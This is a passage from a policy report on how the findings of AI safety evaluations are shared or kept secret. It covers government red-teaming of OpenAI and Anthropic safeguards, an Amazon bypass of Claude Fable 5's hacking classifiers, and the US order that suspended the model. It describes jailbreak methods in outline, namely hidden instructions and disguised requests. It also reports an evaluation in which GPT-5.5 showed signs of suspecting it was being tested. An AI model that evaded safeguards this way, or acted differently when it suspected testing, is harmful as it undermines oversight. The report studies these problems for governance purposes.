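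The Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some, and changed how it enforced its rules or retrained its classifiers in response to others. OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix the problems in any single report, so the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent may be unusual. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. They also set off many alarms while developing one, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

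Anthropic gave US and UK government evaluators early versions of its classifiers, details of how they worked, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the evaluators misled some classifiers with hidden instructions and got past others by disguising harmful requests. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The company does not say how long any repair took. When it published its account in September, it was still using another universal jailbreak from the evaluators to improve its defences.

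OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. They named the kinds of attack and repair but left out the prompts. The governments added little. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both confirm that the work took place and refer readers to the companies' websites. NIST credits CAISI with "concrete security improvements" but does not repeat the repair time.

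The participants had an incentive to describe the work as a success, and the companies decided which weaknesses to mention. If a developer had ignored a report or taken six months to act on it, these accounts would probably not reveal it. We also can't tell from them whether publication would have made the repairs faster. OpenAI could hardly have repaired ChatGPT Agent much sooner, and publishing the attack that day would have exposed its users. A public deadline might have sped up the repairs that took weeks or months, but nobody outside the companies knows how long each weakness stayed open.

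### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Fable's classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards in the weeks before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

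Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Politico's source said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model. In Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), a person familiar with the matter names Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as one of those who warned officials. Amazon would not confirm any such conversation.

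Officials acted within about a day, but the two sides disagree about what happened during that time. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government imposed the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to repair the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company was given 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. These accounts could all be true if officials discussed the bypass with Anthropic for a day without explaining why they thought it so dangerous.

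The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set out how to apply for a licence, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg journalists who saw the letter and whose report appears in The Straits Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. His legal grounds hint at the government's concern. One was a rule for technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To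 Advanced AI Models*.

On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though the company had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. This gave its engineers enough detail to start on a fix. But the letter did not specify what standard the fix had to meet, so they could not know whether blocking this one technique would bring the models back.

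The government may also have withheld information that Anthropic could have used. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised Chinese access with it. The company keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate such bypasses. If the suspicion was well founded, Anthropic's staff could have searched for the group's accounts, but only if someone had told them what to look for.

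The order also took the models away from people who could help with the repair or use them for defence in other ways. Anthropic's foreign employees lost permission to use them. One export-control expert told Reuters that the order even stopped the company's British and Canadian staff from doing research and development. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to TechSpot.

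### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the bypass had let through only requests of that kind. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed the research and found "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this".

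Sacks replied that a bypass that let people operate a cyber weapon must be serious. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a stronger version of the government's case. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if Fable's safeguards were easy to bypass, the public version might be dangerous too.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little help. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because Amazon's researchers may not have tried it on the hardest tasks. Anthropic says the bypass did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but its account does not describe testing the bypass on tasks that only Mythos can do. An independent evaluator could run that test and publish the result without revealing the prompts.

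Nobody had the job of settling the disagreement. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Lutnick acted before the classified tests under the June executive order could have started. It also notes that the order leaves open what happens when government testers and a developer disagree about how serious a weakness is. A similar dispute could therefore arise over a classified finding, and fewer outsiders would be able to examine the evidence.

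### Senator Warner's account

A more alarming story about Mythos came out the day before the order. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA, had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". TechSpot, citing The Economist, describes this as an authorised exercise. No government agency has publicly confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

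Warner has access to a great deal of secret intelligence, but his account is second-hand, and the public does not know which systems the exercise covered, how much help the model had, or what counted as breaking in. IBTimes UK understood him to mean nearly every system the NSA had tested the model against, which could be far fewer than nearly all of the government's classified systems.

TechSpot calls Warner's story the most cited explanation for the order, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, and Sacks defended the decision by pointing to the bypass. The exercise could have made officials more nervous about any weakness in Fable's safeguards, but it could not have shown them whether Amazon's technique gave users the abilities that Mythos had displayed.

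If Warner's account is accurate, the finding was most urgent for the people who run the classified networks. They needed to know which weaknesses the model had used, and the NSA could tell them through classified channels. Secrecy works well for such a finding because most of the people who must make the repairs already have clearances, although outsiders cannot tell whether the repairs have been made.

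### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), but the government did not disclose the risks that had worried it. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day.

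By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes Fable less useful. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic promised to work with officials on security and notify them of malicious activity in return for the lifting of the controls, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them.

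Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, evaluators inside the Commerce Department approved of safeguards that Lutnick, the head of the department, had found inadequate. CAISI's own report could show whether its evaluators disagreed with him or had tested something else. But days before the order, the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded about Anthropic's own safeguards.

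No one can know whether publishing Amazon's report at the start would have worked better. More experts could have judged how serious the bypass was, and officials would have had to defend the order against their criticism. But anyone with access to Fable could have tried the technique before Anthropic blocked it.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to tell people how serious a bypass is without describing it. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it wants to score each bypass by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily other people could find it. A developer could send the scores to officials at once and share the prompts only with the engineers who need them.

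Such scores would not have ended the argument over Fable, but they might have shown where the two sides disagreed. Anthropic would have given Amazon's bypass a low score on the first question, since weaker models could do the same things. If officials had given it a high score, both sides would have known which test to run next. But the scores depend on evidence that most people cannot see, and a developer has an incentive to give low scores to weaknesses in its own product. Someone in government would therefore need enough access to try the bypass and check the scores.

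## Who else might use the findings

Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards by itself, but it could not fix other companies' software or prepare a hospital for an attack. People outside the company have to do that, and they need to know about the danger first. Since April 2026, both Anthropic and the US government have chosen outsiders to use powerful models early or to receive reports of software flaws. These outsiders have found far more flaws than anyone has repaired. Rival developers, foreign governments and hackers working for the evaluator's own government might also want the findings, and not only for defence.

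### The people who run and repair software

If warned, power companies, water utilities, banks and hospitals could disconnect a vulnerable system, watch it more closely, or have staff ready to run it by hand. They can rarely fix it themselves, because another company wrote the software. They have little reason to attack anyone, but somebody could steal a warning about weak control systems from one of them and use it to choose targets.

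The technical details have to go to maintainers, the people who look after a program's code. Many are volunteers working on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Gold (2026) recalls in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that one critical bug in such software left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack in 2021.

Flaws in open-source projects are hard to keep secret because maintainers usually fix them in public. An attacker who watches the code can sometimes work out the flaw before users install the new version. Wrong reports also take up maintainers' time. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor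 flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They were to use it to find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

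Letting partners run the model themselves avoids much of the problem of deciding whom to tell about a flaw. A bank could test its own code and keep the results, so Anthropic did not have to find the flaws and choose how much to disclose. The bank could also check programs that no evaluator had thought of testing. But each partner then has a tool that a thief or a dishonest employee could use against somebody else.

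On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to include about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but the maker of a prescription program used by 40 hospitals would probably not qualify.

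Large companies with their own engineers have repaired many of the flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Google patched 62 Chrome flaws that a later, unreleased Claude model had found (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*). Open-source maintainers have had more trouble. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

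The available totals come from three different counts. The table's first row comes from Anthropic's May update. The second combines a survey of partners with Anthropic's own scanning, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, took the third from Anthropic's public ledger.

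| What the count covers | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Flaws found by 33 partners and by Anthropic, as announced in October | about 135,000 | over 9,300 patches |
| All findings in Anthropic's ledger on 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The rows are not comparable because one patch can fix several flaws, and the ledger's total includes many findings that nobody outside Anthropic has checked. The ledger also seems to miss repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that it listed 202 fixed flaws in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. But the gap between discovery and repair is too large for record-keeping errors to explain. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

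Many findings may also matter less than the totals suggest. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the company's data and objected that the company withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic was following the usual practice of coordinated disclosure when it withheld them.

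Waiting is also risky, because other people may find the same flaws. VulnCheck took the roughly 1,650 duplicates in the November ledger as a sign that this was happening. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) instead explains that many of the findings Anthropic had reported duplicated its own other findings. Garrity has better evidence. Maintainers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them. Someone else had found those flaws or removed them by accident, and an attacker could have found them too.

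In the earlier model of a race between repair and attack, telling more people helps only if repairs speed up. Glasswing shows that they may not, because an overworked volunteer who receives 50 reports a week instead of five does not write ten times as many patches. Customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic thinks this went faster largely because companies were fixing their own code. Paying engineers to help open-source projects would probably protect more people than sending volunteers more findings.

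In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a similar programme and created three levels of access. The lowest is for defensive work, and security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for it. The next level allows authorised attacks on a customer's systems. The highest is only for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic vets these organisations together with the US government.

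### Trusted partners and Gold Eagle

The US government had already begun to choose recipients. When the Commerce Department relaxed its suspension of Mythos 5 on 26 June, it restored access for roughly 100 American organisations. Everyone else, including foreign companies and agencies that might have used the model for defence, had to wait at least four more days.

Executive Order 14409 makes this kind of choice part of a standing programme by letting the government help select a covered model's trusted partners. The order's stated purpose includes strengthening "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns companies that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration.

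Trusted partners receive the model but may not receive the findings. The order mentions only developers and researchers as people agencies may share their classified assessments with. A power company could therefore spend a month using the model to test its billing system without learning that the NSA had used the same model to break into the type of controller that runs its substations.

The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon jointly run Gold Eagle, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws. Banks, utilities, and AI and security companies take part. A White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would keep companies from duplicating work on the same flaws, confirm that reported flaws were real, and bring industry and government engineers together to fix the most important ones.

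According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the platform that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already used to contact software makers. This addresses one of Glasswing's difficulties, because maintainers should receive fewer repeated or false reports. But maintainers still have to write the patches, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to do so.

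The White House claimed at the launch that Gold Eagle was already collecting flaws and helping to distribute patches. Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) repeats the claim, but neither account gives the number of flaws or patches. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run the programme from day to day. Nor had it specified how it would protect the data, and a central list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power grids would be a very attractive target for theft.

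### Who gets chosen

Neither the order nor any public document sets out how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says this gives the executive "a great deal of discretion", which it could use against companies it dislikes. A security firm with early access to a powerful model can sell something its competitors can't, so a rival that was unfairly passed over could lose a lot of business.

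The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish the criteria for partners after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The criteria would be "function-based", meaning they would describe what a partner does. A company that thought it qualified could then make its case, and Congress could check whether the partners met the criteria.

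The proposal also covers the classified tests. As the federation reads the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint assessors from research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

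The federation concedes that another assessor would take money and time, and the government has only 30 days with a model. The centres also depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, for much of their work, a weakness the federation does not dwell on. Although they would have no stake in flattering a developer, they might hesitate to embarrass the Pentagon.

The closest thing to an official reply came three weeks later, when the government refused Protect Democracy's records request on national security grounds. Publishing the partners' names could help attackers, but publishing the criteria for access would reveal little. Anthropic has published which kinds of organisation may apply for each of its access levels, but not a full list of members. An attacker learns from this only that power companies are likely to be members, which anyone could guess.

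### More recipients, more leaks

The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of organisations that know a secret, even if each one is careful. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations leaks it is then 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200, which are roughly the sizes of Glasswing before and after its June expansion.

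The arithmetic applies to a finding that everyone receives, such as a warning about one flaw in a common program. It applies less to Glasswing, where a partner that searches its own code can leak only the flaws in that code. Nobody can take back a finding once it has been shared, but Anthropic can also close a partner's account if somebody steals the login.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It lists seven risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or find ways round its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose information by accident, lose control of its passwords or keep its access after the work has ended.

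Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. The lowest lets an evaluator only ask questions and read answers. The middle level adds permissions such as fine-tuning the model and seeing the probabilities behind each answer, and the highest includes the weights and training data. More access allows a more rigorous evaluation but does more damage if something goes wrong. The researchers recommend familiar precautions, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that someone will break in.

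The study, which Google supported, rests on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its severity ratings are therefore informed judgements, not counts of leaks, and cannot replace the invented 1% with a real number. The study also leaves out government evaluators, but its precautions suit a utility or a foreign agency just as well. For example, a hospital has very little to leak if it is told only to install an update by Friday.

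### Rival developers

Competitors could use some findings to make their own models safer. A method of getting round safeguards that works on one company's model may work on others, and engineers at those companies could block it before attackers try it. A developer could also abandon a training method that had made another company's model deceptive. Anthropic shared its approach to nuclear filters with other companies for a similar reason.

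A dangerous-capability score also shows how good the model is in general. A model that is very skilled at hacking is probably good at programming too, so a rival that sees the score before release may learn that it is falling behind. Shevlane and colleagues worry that the rival would then sacrifice safety to catch up. They suggest that developers promptly tell each other about unexpected or important misbehaviour, while revealing as little as possible about how they trained the model. For dangerous capabilities, developers would report only that a model had passed certain thresholds, set high enough to reveal little, and share more once the model is on sale.

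Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar result in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their mathematical model, teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking less care. The danger in the model rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety by exactly the amount needed to beat them.

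Ignorance of a competitor's capabilities can also drive a race, so secrecy calms a race only if companies do not overestimate each other. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and demanded more missiles in response. The Soviet Union was behind, but much of the evidence was secret. A developer that wrongly fears a competitor's unreleased model might likewise skip tests that it would have run if it had seen that model's evaluation score.

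A rule could delay the release of detailed scores until a model is on sale, but let developers warn each other about broken safeguards at once. This would do little to hinder defenders, since competitors can test the model themselves by then.

### Allies and adversaries

An allied government can protect hospitals and power stations that an American agency cannot reach, and its evaluators may notice a mistake in the findings. Some allied bodies have joined the existing programmes. RTTNews (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, among those that gained access to Glasswing in June. A finding can also leak from an ally. The ally may have its own hackers, or companies that compete with the developer, so a government that shares a finding usually wants a say in how the ally uses it.

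Rival states could use a finding to carry out an attack. Shevlane and colleagues also fear that a striking result might persuade them to invest in new weapons programmes, cyber operations or digital repression.

Some findings, however, should be shared even with an adversary. Chinese and American hospitals use some of the same open-source programs, and a public patch protects both. No government wants a terrorist group to make a contagious virus, because it would spread across borders. An evaluator who found a better way to recognise requests for help making one could share it with developers in a rival country at little risk, provided that the method did not also teach people how to avoid detection. Sharing the test that showed what the model could do would be much riskier.

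### Hackers on the evaluator's own side

The NSA protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director also commands the military's hacking force. If one of its evaluators finds a flaw in a program used worldwide, the agency can have the flaw fixed or use it to spy. It cannot do both for long, because the patch would also protect the foreign governments it spies on.

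The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat at the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to object. If they cannot agree, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The members consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying, policing or war. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision each year.

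Critics object that the process is based on policy rather than law, that the NSA runs the secretariat despite having an interest in the result, and that agreements with contractors or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the review. They also have few numbers to judge it by. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept secret.

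Their best-known example is EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA built to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. After the agency learned that someone had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, criminals or spies used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The NSA's secrecy was not the only cause, since many of the victims had not installed the patch in the two months it had been available, but an earlier warning would have given them years to do so.

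Defenders of the process answer that no government would give up spying on its enemies' computers, and that others don't find most of the flaws a government keeps secret. RAND's finding that few flaws are rediscovered supports the second point, but AI models have since made flaws much easier to find. The charter requires the board to consider how likely others are to find a flaw, so the board should now disclose more.

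The process may also be too slow and too narrow for AI evaluations. Its members discuss flaws one by one, but 33 Glasswing partners found about 129,000 in four months. The charter deals with weaknesses in computer systems, so it may not cover an elicitation method that makes a model a better hacker. If so, the NSA could keep such a method for its own operations without asking anyone. Nothing public shows that it has done so, but because it attacks as well as defends, it has a reason to share as little as the executive order allows.

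Gold Eagle raises the same worry for companies, since the Pentagon is one of its partners. A bank may hesitate to report an unpatched flaw if it suspects that military hackers will see the report first. A published rule against using Gold Eagle's reports for attacks would help, and publishing it would not reveal any flaws.

### Defence that looks like attack

Even if a government uses its secret findings only for defence, other countries may not believe it. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon team had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had made harmless bacteria in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to produce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax like one that Russian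 scientists had made, to test the American vaccine against it.

The Nevada project was close to what evaluators now call an uplift study. It tested whether people without special supplies could complete a dangerous task, and the result could help officials decide which purchases to watch. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing germ weapons or the means of delivering them, while allowing work on protection. Some government lawyers and outside experts thought the bomb violated the convention whatever its purpose. Officials replied that the bomb lacked parts it needed to work and that all three projects were defensive.

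Other governments could not check whether the projects were for defence. The United States had not mentioned them in the declarations that treaty members make each year to reassure each other, and in July 2001 it had rejected a plan for international inspections. If American spies had discovered a secret germ factory and a test bomb in Iran, few people in Washington would have accepted that they were for defence.

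Such suspicion made the Soviet germ weapons programme easier to justify. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, yet the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were lying. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway.

Foreign governments now know that the NSA can examine the strongest American models before almost anyone else and draw out their hacking abilities, but they cannot see whether it then repairs anything. The executive order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the terms are secret. The comparison with biology is imperfect, because no treaty bans hacking tools and every large state already assumes that the NSA has them. Secret tests of whether a model can help make a germ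 weapon would be closer to the projects of 2001, since a rival that misread them might resume work on weapons that most countries have given up.

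## What evaluators gain and lose by secrecy

AI evaluators' salaries, contracts and careers depend on people who may dislike what they find. Secrecy can protect an evaluator who reports bad results to those people, because the results don't embarrass anyone in public. It can also hide a test that the evaluator made too easy. The table compares the usual position of each kind of evaluator.

| | Developer's own testers | Third-party evaluators | Government evaluators |
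|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | Foundations, governments and sometimes developers | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access to an unreleased model | Their own managers | The developer | The developer, voluntarily in the United States |
| Who can stop publication | Their own managers | The developer, through a contract | Political superiors and officials who classify information |
| What a missed danger costs them | Part of the damage from a disaster | Their reputation | Blame, if anyone learns of the test |
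| What a leak costs them | Their jobs | Future access, and perhaps a lawsuit | Jobs, clearances and perhaps prison |

### Developers testing their own models

Most evaluations that the public hears about are the developers' own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the reports developers publish about their models) and classes 68% of the evaluations as internal.

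A tester who finds a dangerous ability may delay a product that the company has spent heavily to build. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. A manager can drop a test on hospital software and report, without falsifying any result, that the model passed all the others.

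Developers also have good reasons to want accurate tests. They can find a fault before it causes a costly incident, win over cautious customers, and have evidence to show a court if something goes wrong. But other people would suffer most of the damage from a major attack, so a company that considers only its own losses will test too little. Customers could partly correct this by paying more for well-tested models, if they could recognise them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if they can't, careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones without paying for good testing.

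A tester who objects to a release may have no rule to cite. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The policies were unclear about who makes the final decision or can veto it, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, and a company's staff may do more than its policy requires.

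Confidentiality lets testers inside the company be blunt. It is easier to write "we did not try hard enough on the biology tasks" in a private memo than in a system card that journalists and competitors will read. But the memo's only readers may be the managers who want to release the model. If they ignore it, the tester can either give up or leak the memo, and would probably be fired for leaking it.

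### Outside evaluators and their contracts

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, which comes with a contract. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) uses "third-party" only for researchers who have no contract with the developer, and calls those with a contract "second-party". By that definition, many of the best-known independent evaluators are second-party when they do their most important work.

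OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may use their work for research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish it. If OpenAI has not released a model by the proposed date of publication, the model's answers are confidential, and so is anything the evaluators create or discover by using it. Evaluators would therefore need permission to describe a finding that led OpenAI to cancel a model. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets.

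OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has let evaluators publish results that complicate its claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites one such result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might cause someone to block its release or remove its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the samples without the threat. Publishing this finding let readers see why the reassuring result might not be reliable. Outsiders cannot count the reports that OpenAI declined to approve, because an evaluator who complained about a refusal could be breaking the contract.

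OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. This rules out the most direct financial influence, but an evaluator with few customers still has to think about the next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work that cover access to the model, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

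A developer can limit what a report reveals without vetoing it, by giving evaluators too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also influence how evaluators use the time. OpenAI gives evaluators advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its programming tool. When the AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied.

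This help probably makes the tests stronger. In one of the Institute's hacking evaluations, the model's performance improved by up to 59% when the testers let it process 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 10 million. But evaluators who use only the developer's tools and questions are likely to miss the same weaknesses the developer missed.

Outside evaluators gain a lot by agreeing to confidentiality. OpenAI has given some of them models with fewer safeguards and let them read the models' reasoning, which it probably wouldn't have done if they could publish freely. They can also report a serious flaw without publicly embarrassing the company. But secrecy also lets the company punish an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluators back, without anyone else knowing why. Evaluators who work for several developers have even more reason to be discreet, since one leak could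 end their access to every developer's models.

Researchers who refuse such contracts avoid the veto but can usually test only released models. They may also lose their accounts or face legal action. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection, and that developers' policies often discouraged the evaluators' work.

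### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own inspectors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment measured how changing this arrangement affected inspectors' honesty.

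Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year, who visited three times, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. A factory could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But factories that disclosed their audit fees paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

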